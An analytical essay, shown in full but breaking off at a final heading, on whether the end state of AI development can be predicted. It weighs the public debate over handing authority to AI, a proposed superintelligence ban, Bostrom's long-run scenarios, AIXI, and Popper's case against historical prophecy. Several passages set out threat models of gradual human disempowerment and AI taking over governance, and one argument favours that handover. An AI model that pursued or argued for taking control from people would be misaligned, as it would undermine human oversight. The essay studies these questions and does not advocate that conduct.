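# Whether the end game of AI development can be foreseen, and how to decide now if it cannot

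## What the end game of AI means and which decisions depend on it

The end game of AI development is the lasting state of the world it leads to, whether or not anyone chose that state. It could be human extinction, permanent rule by machines, or a rich society whose members still run their own affairs. Most people who discuss the subject have two levels of machine ability in mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human thinking work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans, or than large organisations of humans, across nearly all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses the comparison with organisations. This is a high standard, because a machine that outthinks any single physicist may still be less capable than a physics institute.

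In November 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies argued in public over one possible end game. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios that some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. They argue that people have good reason to stop driving once statistics show that self-driving cars crash less often than human drivers. Similarly, once AI prevents disasters or cures diseases better than any human, refusing to hand over control begins to look irrational or even unethical. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", as Castro (2026)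 reported for Newsweek in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded on the day the Axios story appeared, writing that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling the handover of governance a "terrible idea", the words Altman had used. Amodei distinguished governing from completing particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a program from start to finish. His view on those tasks is "mixed", and he would accept limits on some of them, above all on AI that builds the next AI with too little human supervision.

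So the stated positions are closer together than they appeared in the headlines. But Amodei's reply answers only part of Mills's report. Citing unnamed sources, Mills described what some employees expect to happen as well as what they would welcome, and a person can think government by machines is a terrible idea and still expect it to happen.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has safety rules in force, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Associated Press story *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). *The Ban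 Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This definition is broader than the usual one because it includes AI that only matches human performance, so the ban would also cover AGI.

The bill rests on a forecast. Besides superintelligence itself, it would outlaw any system with one of six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, the first being the capacity to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Del Schlangen objected, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), that the sponsors themselves describe today's models as able to automate such research, so the bill would criminalise existing products for what later ones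 might do. This seems right as a reading of the text, but it is less clear whether it counts against the bill. Someone who expects people to lose control soon after AI begins to build better AI will want the law to apply before that point, and will think only a ban that covers precursors is worth passing. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), opposes a permanent ban but thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, until people know better how to regulate AI and make it do what they intend. That makes sense if preparation can turn a bad outcome into a good one. Supporting a permanent ban requires believing that preparation would not be enough, or that superintelligence would not be worth having even if it were safe.

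### Three senses of "end game"

These arguments go wrong partly because "end game" can mean at least three things, and people switch between them without noticing.

The end game of AI can mean the most that AI could ever do. Genewein and colleagues put Universal AI at the far end of their scale. It is a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns and acts as well as possible across every environment a computer could simulate. No physical machine can run it in full, so it serves as a limit to measure against. Even extremely capable AI could do less than people tend to assume. Genewein and colleagues point out that superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be sure it could cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate.

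The end game of AI can also mean the lasting arrangement of society and power: who makes the decisions, who owns what, and whose interests the institutions serve. Nobody can infer this arrangement from the limits of what AI can do. As Nick Bostrom writes in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), people who obtain a capability will not necessarily use it in a particular way, or at all.

The arrangement could also come about without anyone deciding on it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence without a coup or a plot among machines. It argues that economies and states have served human interests largely because they needed human labour and cooperation. As machines become more competitive in one job after another, firms and governments come under pressure to use fewer people or lose out to rivals that do. Companies that profit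 from automation then use the money to influence politics and culture in its favour, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. This is an argument about incentives, and no case of the whole process has been measured. But it poses a problem for Amodei's line between tasks and governance, because a country could automate only tasks, each for a good reason, and still find after some decades that its elections no longer decide much.

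Finally, the phrase can mean the ends worth reaching. This is a question about value, which we can't answer by knowing the ceiling or the arrangement. Bostrom avoids calling the growth of technical ability "progress" because the word implies that things are getting better, which may not be so. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, named human empowerment and continued human control as an end of this kind. They gave it as their reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

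The argument from self-driving cars uses all three senses. It begins with capability (the machine will do it better), infers an arrangement (so the machine will decide), and ends with value (and so it should). The first inference assumes that the abler party ends up in charge. The second assumes that only results matter, not who chose them. That is nearly harmless for driving, because almost everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better. But much of governing consists of settling what should count as better, so a record of good results cannot justify machine control there in the same way. Amodei says something close to this when he compares machine rule with autocracy, which he would reject even if it were more efficient.

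### Predicting an end and choosing one

Predicting how AI development will end is different from choosing the end people should try to bring about. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has complained that his industry confuses the two. In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, Ball spoke of a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. "The silent consensus is not consensus because people agree it is good," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). On his account, people share it because it seems inevitable to them. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes one such person, an employee of a large AI company who could see no option other than rule by AI once superintelligence arrives. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, though he thought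 it much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. The remark is anonymous and secondhand, but Teslo often heard the same attitude after moving to San Francisco.

The confusion can run in either direction. Someone who thinks an outcome is certain stops looking for ways to prevent it, and if enough people with influence do so, the outcome becomes more likely. Someone who finds an outcome hateful may come to treat it as unlikely, which is no better. Ball says he despises the silent consensus, but he also argues against it on factual grounds. He says that people who held the view five or ten years ago, if told what AI can do today, would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This argument is weaker than it sounds because it depends on a guess about what those people would have said, and at most it shows that they misjudged how soon the outcome would arrive, though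 they might still be right that it will.

Predicting and deciding need each other. A decision requires a conditional prediction, which Bostrom gives in the form "if x is done, y will result". An unconditional prediction, such as that machines will take over whatever anyone does, leaves nothing to decide.

### How the expected end changes a decision

These disagreements bear most directly on whether to speed up or slow down AI development. In September 2026, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and promised to keep the American lead over China. The same week, Sanders called it irresponsible to let companies keep making more advanced systems if their leaders admit that they are losing control. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports both statements. Trump and Sanders agree that a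 great deal is at stake, but they disagree about what will determine the end game, and the right speed depends on the answer.

A small calculation using credences and expected values shows this. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, so someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain thinks rain is 30% likely. The expected value of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

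All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a good lasting condition is worth 100 points and a bad one 0, and that slowing down always subtracts 2 points because people wait longer for cures and other benefits. If the end depends on whether developers can control superintelligence when they build it, suppose the chance of a good end is 60% at the present pace and 80% at a slower one. If it depends on which country builds superintelligence first, suppose the chance is 70% at the present pace and 50% at a slower one. Genewein and colleagues also leave open the possibility that AGI proves to be a "normal technology" with effects no larger than those of the internet. In that case the end is good at either pace, and slowing down only subtracts the 2 points.

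| What the end depends on | Value at the present pace | Value at a slower pace |
|---|---|---|
| Whether developers can control superintelligence | 60 | 78 |
| Which country builds it first | 70 | 48 |
| Neither, because AI is a normal technology | 100 | 98 |

Suppose someone's credences in the three rows are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The present pace then has an expected value of 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 100 = 71, and the slower pace has 0.5 × 78 + 0.3 × 48 + 0.2 × 98 = 73, so slowing down is better. If the credences are instead 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the present pace has an expected value of 72 and the slower pace 70, so keeping the present pace is better. Few people could say with confidence whether their own credence in the first row is 0.4 or 0.5.

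A change of values can also flip the answer, even if every probability stays the same. Suppose, using the first set of credences, that when developers lose control, the result is rule by a benevolent AI. That outcome was worth 0 in the calculation above, but someone who thinks it would be a fairly good life for humanity might value it at 60. The first row then becomes 84 at the present pace and 90 at the slower one. The totals become 83 and 79, so this person should prefer the present pace. Two people could therefore agree on every forecast and still vote differently on the Sanders bill.

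Not everyone who supports the bill reasons by expected value. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it on the ground that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not play such games. A wide spread of outcomes does not by itself lower the expected value, so Uribe's argument is better read as a refusal to gamble with everyone's future, even at fair odds. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who also backs the bill, instead forecast that existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the present path. Better news about safety ought to sway Scholz, but it might not sway Uribe unless it almost entirely ruled out disaster.

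### Macrostrategy and the origins of the question

Macrostrategy is the study of how present decisions affect the long-run fate of humanity. Its practitioners ask which features of the distant future anyone can influence now, and which facts, if discovered, would reverse a plan that looks sensible. Bostrom traces the underlying question to the major religions' teachings about the end of the world, and to Kant, Hegel and Marx, whose philosophies gave history a direction. He also cites the economist Robert Heilbroner, who held that until about the eighteenth century hardly anyone expected the material conditions of life to change. People began to think of technology as taking humanity in a direction only once they could see it change within a lifetime. Even in 2009, Bostrom found that people rarely tried to form correct beliefs about the far future, rather than using it for satire, entertainment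 or political mobilisation. For AI the question is as old as the field, since Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener were already writing about the consequences of thinking machines in 1950.

People now hold four broad views about the end game of AI, and one person can hold several of them. The first is that the end is easier to foresee than the path to it. The second is that nobody can foresee the end, because it depends on knowledge and concepts that nobody has yet. The third is that we should choose a state to aim for and plan backwards from it. That state could be final, or it could be an intermediate one such as the philosopher William MacAskill's "viatopia", a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. The fourth is that we should solve the problems at hand and adapt as new ones appear.

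People who hold the four views disagree on four points. They draw different lessons from the record of long-range forecasts. They disagree about how long, if at all, people can still steer the outcome before lock-in, the point after which later people cannot change it. They also disagree about how to decide when nobody can list all the possible outcomes, although the table above is laid out as if it were a complete list, and about how to decide while it remains uncertain which ends are worth reaching.

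## The view that the end is easier to foresee than the path

Bostrom argues in *The Future of Humanity* that prediction does not always get harder the further ahead we look. If we know a traveller's destination, we may be able to say where she will be after five hours but not after one. He suggests that the very distant future may even be easier to predict than the nearer future, since much of it is a matter for cosmology.

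The example works because the traveller has chosen a destination and will correct a wrong turn. Humanity has not chosen one, so people who hold this view need another reason to expect different paths to end in the same place. Bostrom offers two. The first is that technology accumulates, so later generations can find a capability that an earlier one missed. The second is that some conditions, such as extinction, are much easier to enter than to leave. For AI in particular, mathematics also limits what any machine can do, however people build it.

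He claims only that our knowledge of the future lies somewhere between knowing exactly what will happen and having no idea. He treats predictability as a matter of degree, so a person has some foresight if she can rule out a single scenario, or show that one set of probabilities is less reasonable than another.

### Four kinds of future

Bostrom sorts the long-run possibilities into four families. Extinction is the simplest to describe, and the few scholars who had estimated its probability when he wrote thought it was high. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance of human extinction within five centuries at 30%, and the astronomer Martin Rees thought humanity's odds of surviving the twenty-first century were no better than even. Bostrom warns that people who think the danger is severe are more likely to write books about it, so these estimates may overstate the risk.

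In the second family, recurrent collapse, civilisation keeps falling and recovering forever. This requires a strangely precise cause, one that brings down every advanced civilisation, including those that understand it and try to prevent it, but never kills everyone.

A plateau, in which technology levels off not far above where it is now, would require something almost as odd. A technical obstacle would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, because any one of them might be enough to transform human life. If people instead decided to stop, every country and underground group would have to comply for tens of thousands of years. The surveillance or mind control that could enforce such a decision might itself change human life beyond recognition.

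The last family is posthumanity, by which Bostrom means a radical change in the basic conditions of life, such as population size, lifespan or how much control people have over what they experience. It doesn't require changes to anyone's body.

He does not rule out any of the four completely. But an endless cycle of collapse and a plateau both require civilisation to stay within a narrow band of development, which becomes less likely the longer the period. Over very long periods, his argument therefore leaves extinction and posthumanity as the main candidates. A plateau is somewhat more likely to last than a cycle of collapse, because an extremely stable government might prevent change.

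### The Technological Completion Conjecture

The case for posthumanity rests partly on what Bostrom calls the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that if efforts at scientific and technological development "do not effectively cease", then humanity will obtain every important basic capability "that could be obtained through some possible technology". He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where you pour determines where the first piles form, but if you keep pouring, the sand eventually fills the whole box.

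The conjecture is about capabilities, and more than one technology can supply the same capability. For example, AI might think faster and better than any human, but so might an upload, which is a human brain scanned in enough detail to run as a program. Someone who accepts the conjecture can be confident that the capability will arrive without knowing which technology will provide it. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk at Oxford, put the idea more loosely, saying that people will eventually develop all generally useful technologies unless civilisation collapses. That claim is stronger and easier to doubt.

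Bostrom names two ways the original conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult for people ever to reach. Or some important capability might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though research continues. The Sanders–Casar bill is an attempt to bring about the second case, since it would permanently prevent superintelligence while leaving most science alone. By Bostrom's reasoning about plateaus, an American law could only delay superintelligence unless every other country joined the ban and kept to it permanently. The conjecture also does not cover the case where research stops altogether, for instance because nobody is left to do it.

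Even if the conjecture holds, governments can still choose the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. At one step of an argument in the 2014 talk, Bostrom reasons that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology, the building of machines from molecular parts, because superintelligence could protect people against nanotechnological weapons, while nanotechnology would not make superintelligence safer. But each new consideration in the argument reverses the advice of the last, so someone with a firm belief about where AI development will end may still be unsure which path to recommend.

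Knowing that people will obtain every possible capability is also of little use without some idea of which ones are possible. For this, Bostrom turns to "theoretical applied science", the engineer Eric Drexler's name for the study of machines that nobody can yet build. The researcher specifies a design and uses established physical laws, often in computer simulations, to work out whether it would hold together and what it could do. *Theoretical Applied Science*, an essay on the website Nanotechnology Now, describes this as a bridge between science, which develops and tests theories, and engineering, which applies only the most reliable of them. Critics complain that people in the field talk and never build anything. The essay replies that this judges them as ordinary engineers, when most of them are not trying to bring out a product even in the next decade.

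A successful design on paper sets a lower bound on what technology can do, even if the machine that people finally build looks nothing like it. Drexler's book *Nanosystems* (1992) is the best-known attempt, and Bostrom reports that experts had still not agreed whether its molecular machinery was feasible. *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, argues that living cells already show that molecular machinery is possible in principle, because they make new molecules with great precision, process information and convert energy. But cells work differently from Drexler's scaled-down mechanical parts, and their existence does not show how to engineer the same abilities. Similarly, the human brain shows that matter can support human intelligence, but leaves open how much further a machine could go.

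### Leaving the present condition

The other reason to expect different paths to converge is that there may be attractor states, which a civilisation tends to stay in once it enters them. In the 2014 talk Bostrom describes two: extinction and technological maturity, in which a civilisation has nearly all the capabilities that physics allows and can spread between the stars. The present human condition lies between them and is "metastable", meaning that it can last for a while but is more likely to have ended the longer one waits. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can stand on the launch pad for a long time and coast through space for even longer, but it cannot hover for ever.

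Bostrom gives no rates, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose that in each decade humanity has a 1% chance of going extinct and a 3% chance of reaching technological maturity, and that both states are permanent. Humanity then has a 96% chance of remaining in its present condition through one decade, and a 0.96^50, or about 13%, chance of remaining in it through 50. By then, the chance that it has gone extinct is about 22%, and the chance that it has reached maturity is about 65%. Because maturity is three times as likely as extinction in every decade, the chances eventually approach 75% for maturity and 25% for extinction.

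If the two rates are *e* and *m*, the chance of still being in the present condition after *n* decades is (1 − *e* − *m*)ⁿ, and the chance that it eventually ends in extinction is *e*/(*e* + *m*).

| Extinction, per decade | Maturity, per decade | Still in the present condition after 500 years | Final split, extinction to maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 13% | 25 to 75 |
| 3% | 1% | 13% | 75 to 25 |
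| 2% | 6% | 1.5% | 25 to 75 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 82% | 25 to 75 |

Swapping the two rates leaves the 13% unchanged but reverses the outcome. Doubling both, or dividing both by ten, changes how long people wait but not where they end up. So any constant rates above zero are enough to predict that humanity will leave its present condition. Predicting which exit it will take requires knowing the ratio between the rates, and nobody has a record of past technological civilisations from which to estimate it.

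This also helps explain why people who share the model can disagree about the pace of AI development. If the danger of extinction comes mostly from elsewhere and stays at 1%, doubling the chance of maturity to 6% cuts the final risk of extinction from 25% to 14%, which is an argument for speeding up. But if faster development raises the chance of maturity to 6% and the chance of extinction to 3%, the final risk rises to 33%. Bostrom wanted AI to arrive somewhat more slowly than he expected, with more insight and international cooperation in place first.

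The calculation makes the substantial assumption that rates are constant. Bostrom says that a cycle of recurrent collapse must end "with probability one" unless the chance of breaking out shrinks towards zero fast enough. Suppose the combined chance of leaving the present condition is 4% in the first decade and halves every decade after that. Humanity then has a 92% chance of never leaving. Suppose instead that the chance is 4% in the first decade, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on. Humanity then leaves with probability one, but this prediction is of no practical interest, because the chance that humanity has not yet left takes about 8 × 10²² years to fall to 13%, which is trillions of times the present age of the universe.

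The calculation also assumes that the list of possible states is complete. The stable government that prevents all change would be a third attractor. If it had a 1% chance of arising per decade and the original two rates stayed the same, the final split would be 20% extinction, 60% maturity and 20% permanent stagnation. Maturity might not last either. If a mature civilisation had even a tiny constant chance of falling back, extinction would be the only permanent state, and every civilisation would end there given unlimited time. Bostrom answers that the chance of falling back would decline as people settled other solar systems and got past the most dangerous inventions.

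### The theoretical limit of machine intelligence

Technological maturity is a loose idea, but the far end of AI has a mathematical definition. Genewein and colleagues base their scale of intelligence on a measure that two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, had set out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The starting point is an informal definition: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions. An environment is whatever sends the observations and rewards, such as a game of chess. The score of an agent π is

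$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and μ is one of them. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count the most.

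The weighting builds in Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Almost anyone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to follow, even though the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that earned 0.8 in each would score 0.7. An agent that earned 1 in the most complex environment and 0 in the other two would score 0.125. Legg and Hutter say that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has very low universal intelligence because it can only play chess.

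The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, the formal version of universal AI. It considers every computable environment it might be in, starts by assigning higher probabilities to simpler ones, and updates the probabilities as it makes observations. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward over the whole future. AIXI performs best on the weighted average across environments, although a worse agent can get lucky and beat it in a particular one.

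Even this average depends on the choice of programming language, or "reference machine", because the length of the shortest program varies with it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that AIXI has the maximum score if it and the measure use the same language. Switching languages changes an environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. Theorists usually treat this as harmless, but a 20-bit difference changes the environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

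Because of *K*(μ), no computer can run AIXI or calculate the score exactly. Confirming the value of *K*(μ) would require checking every shorter program, and some of those run for ever without producing a result. Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. A search can therefore keep finding shorter descriptions of an environment, but it cannot in general establish that it has found the shortest. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as "only a theoretical definition", unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Programmers can write approximations of AIXI that improve with more computing power, but according to Genewein and colleagues, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains.

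### Limits on real machines

Superintelligence would be far below AIXI on this scale but still far above people. Genewein and colleagues' rough standard is a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

Such a system would still face physical limits. No signal travels faster than light, erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and a finite space with finite energy can hold only so much information. Experiments on living bodies or whole economies take time if nobody can simulate them well enough. Moving matter also takes time and energy, and some arrangements of matter are impossible to build. Measurements have finite precision, which limits both prediction and control. Logic cannot settle some questions, and complexity theory, the study of how much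 computation a problem requires, suggests that many others would take far too long to solve.

Some of these limits are firmer than others. Turing's result is a theorem, but computer scientists have only conjectured that many important problems are hard. According to one such conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed to solve a basic logic puzzle called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation that its AI had produced. This is a reason not to treat such conjectures as permanent limits on machine thought.

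Even a firm limit may be little help in predicting what people want to know. No computer will play provably perfect chess, because the number of possible games is too large, yet programs play superbly by using shortcuts. Shortcuts might also work for curing ageing, so the general limits do not settle whether superintelligence could do it. Genewein and colleagues add that for many problems, the only way to learn how good a shortcut is may be to find it and run it. In those cases nobody can foresee the end, even when the question is only about capability.

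They also list seven practical obstacles that could slow or stop AI's progress from AGI to superintelligence, and what might offset each.

| Possible obstacle | What might offset it |
|---|---|
| Developers run out of good training data | Simulations, and data that AI systems generate |
| Money, chips or energy cannot grow fast enough | Income from AI, more efficient hardware and software |
| Today's neural networks cannot reach AGI | New methods, which weaker AI could help to find |
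| Research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out | AI researchers that firms can copy in large numbers |
| AI trained on human concepts cannot form new ones | Large groups of AI systems, or learning from direct contact with the world |
| Nobody can test general ability beyond the human level | AI that writes and runs the tests |
| Accidents, public anger or governments force a slowdown | Economic and military competition |

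Genewein and colleagues leave open how strong each obstacle is. Their best guess, held with low confidence, is that AI will either level off before AGI or move fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of superintelligence. Progress would stop exactly at the human level only if several obstacles proved insurmountable.

Their figures also suggest that AI progress may be easier to predict in the near term than further ahead. Each year, computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold. Together these multiply "effective compute" by a little over 11 a year, which they round down to 10. That is a useful forecast for next year. Over ten years it gives a factor of 10 billion, but if the true rate is 5 a year, the factor is about 10 million, a thousand times less.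 Knowing that AIXI is somewhere far above does not narrow this range.

### What the end leaves undecided

Even if the Technological Completion Conjecture is true and humanity reaches technological maturity, the resulting civilisation could be run by an elected government, a dictator, or machines that had replaced the people who built them. Bostrom counts a civilisation that gains access to the resources of the cosmos and then fails to use them well as an existential catastrophe, so the 75% in the first calculation is not the chance of a good future. If half of all mature civilisations turned out well, the chance of a good future would be 37.5%.

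The four families leave the political outcome just as open. In discussing plateaus, Bostrom mentions Francis Fukuyama's thesis that liberal democracy is the final form of government, and notes that it could be true even if the human condition changed completely. The opposite thesis could also be true in that case.

We can infer even less about society from universal AI. The Legg–Hutter measure covers every goal that a programmer could express as a computable reward, so an agent with a very high score could pursue almost any goal well, but the score doesn't indicate which goal it will have. AIXI also considers only computable environments, and because AIXI itself is not computable, none of them can contain another AIXI. Researchers have recently extended the theory to several such agents, but the endpoint in the classic theory is a single agent interacting with its environment.

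Genewein and colleagues assume that developers will solve the problem of making AI safe and faithful to human intentions, and they warn that this is not a light assumption. They also do not address how people would thrive among superintelligent machines. Altman, Amodei and Sanders disagree about both matters, and none of them bases an argument on the energy needed to erase a bit.

The view counts against the expectation that the present balance between people and machines will last for centuries without a continuous and worldwide effort to preserve it, and against promises that superintelligence could do anything. Foreseeing who will be in charge would require an argument that social arrangements have attractors too, perhaps because competition or early lock-in selects them. Neither physics nor the theory of computation provides such an argument.

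The view is strongest on technical questions, but it faces a difficulty even there. Theoretical applied science can examine only machines that someone has imagined, so it is open to Karl Popper's objection that nobody can predict knowledge that people have yet to acquire. Bostrom already concedes part of this when he says that we can foresee many of the possible technologies but may not be able to foresee them all.

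## The view that new knowledge and new concepts make the end unforeseeable

The philosopher of science Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on discoveries that nobody can know before someone makes them. He was attacking what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which scholars can work out its next stages. His main target was Marx, who thought capitalism would inevitably give way to socialism. The argument applies equally to the claim that AI development must end in rule by machines.

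### Popper's argument

In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper condensed the argument into a few lines, which McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, examines one at a time. Its core, slightly reworded, is:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
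3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper infers that there can be no science of history comparable to theoretical physics, and that historicism fails because it needs one.

McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted around 1800 that population growth would soon lead to mass starvation. Malthus used the best knowledge of his day, but he could not account for what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births. Marx's forecast also failed. The new knowledge it left out included his own account of the weaknesses of capitalism, which gave capitalists a chance to repair them. Forecasts that people will lose control of AI may likewise fail because they prompt people to prevent it, as supporters of the Sanders–Casar bill hope.

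The first premise is easy to accept for AI, which consists largely of new knowledge. AI may also shorten the period over which forecasts are useful. If it made research five times faster, a forecast made in 2026 for 2036 would be exposed to as many new discoveries as a forecast for 2076 would have been at the old speed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper did not reject all prediction, but distinguished conditional predictions (if X happens, Y will happen) from unconditional prophecies (Y will happen). Most predictions in natural science are conditional. Astronomers can predict the date of an eclipse unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, so they know that the conditions in their laws will continue to hold. Society has none of these properties. Malthus's conditional claim that people will starve if population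 keeps outgrowing the food supply is still true, but he wrongly assumed that the condition would hold.

Popper also accused historicists of confusing trends with laws. A law holds everywhere and always, whereas a trend is a fact about a particular period and may reverse when the conditions behind it change. The roughly elevenfold yearly growth in effective compute is a trend, because it depends on investors, chip factories and programmers continuing as they have. Popper's view that no prediction can rest on a trend seems too strict for next year's computing power, since the conditions seldom change that fast. But he is surely right that someone forecasting several decades ahead would first have to explain the trend and then show that its causes will last.

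In the same preface, quoted by the blog naimisha_forest in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper says he has refuted historical predictions only to the extent that new knowledge may influence the events. An economist can still predict what a tax cut will do under stated conditions. Popper concluded that people should prefer piecemeal engineering, meaning small reforms they can test and correct, to any blueprint for society as a whole.

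### MacIntyre and the invention of the wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre strengthens Popper's argument, which is about facts that people do not yet know, by applying it to ideas that they cannot yet think. In an example he takes from Popper, someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. His friend asks what a wheel is. He describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that he has just invented the wheel himself, so nobody is going to invent it later.

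MacIntyre restricts this claim to *radically* new concepts. Jules Verne's flying machines and the myth of Icarus don't refute it, because anyone who knows about birds and machines can combine the two ideas. He also requires a prediction to have rational grounds. Mother Shipton, a legendary English prophetess, may have foretold aeroplanes in the sixteenth century, but she had no reason to expect them.

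Superintelligence looks more like the flying machine than the wheel. People could imagine it decades before anyone knew how to build it, because it is defined as a much greater degree of something familiar, the ability of skilled people and organisations. But being able to imagine an aeroplane was not enough to foresee air traffic control or the package holiday, and the institutions that grow up around superintelligence may likewise be harder to imagine than superintelligence itself.

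It is hard to tell a new idea from a radically new one without hindsight. The wheel too might count as a combination of familiar ideas, a slice of rolling log with a stick through the middle. The Stone Age forecaster could also have predicted that someone would find an easier way to move heavy loads, without saying how. Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture is this kind of prediction, since it names no particular technology.

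One of MacIntyre's own examples supports this reply. A chess player knows that he and his identical twin always make the same moves in endgames, and he learns that his brother was in the position he now faces yesterday. He can predict that he will make the same move as his brother, but until he decides, he cannot predict that he will move the knight. Whether someone can predict an event may therefore depend on how he describes it.

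MacIntyre also argues that logic makes the future of mathematics unpredictable. He imagines a program that could name some of the unproved statements that mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. He says such a program would need a method for telling which statements are provable, but the logician Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no such method exists for any system rich enough to express arithmetic.

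This does not follow, because Church ruled out a method that gives the right answer for every statement, and MacIntyre's program has to name only a few. The program could also consider only proofs short enough for people to write down. A computer can in principle go through all the proofs up to a given length, though this would usually take absurdly long. Part of MacIntyre's point still holds, because the program would be finding the proofs itself, and the surest way to predict a proof, as with the wheel, is to produce it.

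New concepts are one of MacIntyre's four sources of unpredictability. Another is that people cannot predict their own future decisions. An observer may know someone better than that person knows himself, but the observer cannot predict his own later decisions or how they will affect everyone else. The head of an AI company who forecasts the end game has the same problem, because the end may depend partly on what the company decides to build.

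Social life also resembles a game in which each player tries to predict the others while remaining unpredictable, and gains by misleading them. Real situations are harder to predict than games because they have no fixed list of players and no set boundaries. MacIntyre's example is the Battle of Gettysburg, which he had also discussed in a 1972 lecture (*Alasdair MacIntyre*, 2021). A fairly good player can win a board game of the battle for the Confederates, although Robert E. Lee, a far better general, lost the real one. The player knows in advance which units will arrive and where the fighting will take place, whereas Lee did not know that he was about to fight the Battle of Gettysburg. MacIntyre similarly criticizes a 1968 computer simulation of the Vietnam War, whose predictions the Tet Offensive upset. Its designers considered how to include the missing factors in future studies, but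 MacIntyre thinks there was no definite list of factors to include at the outset.

The remaining source is accident, such as the molehill that killed King William III. None of the four sources requires human choices to escape the laws of nature. A computer could follow fixed rules at every step and still be unable to foresee its own discoveries. Popper claimed to have a formal proof that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. If he is right, a superintelligence might know far more about the future than people do, but it would be just as unable to predict its own discoveries.

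### Deutsch on prophecy and progress

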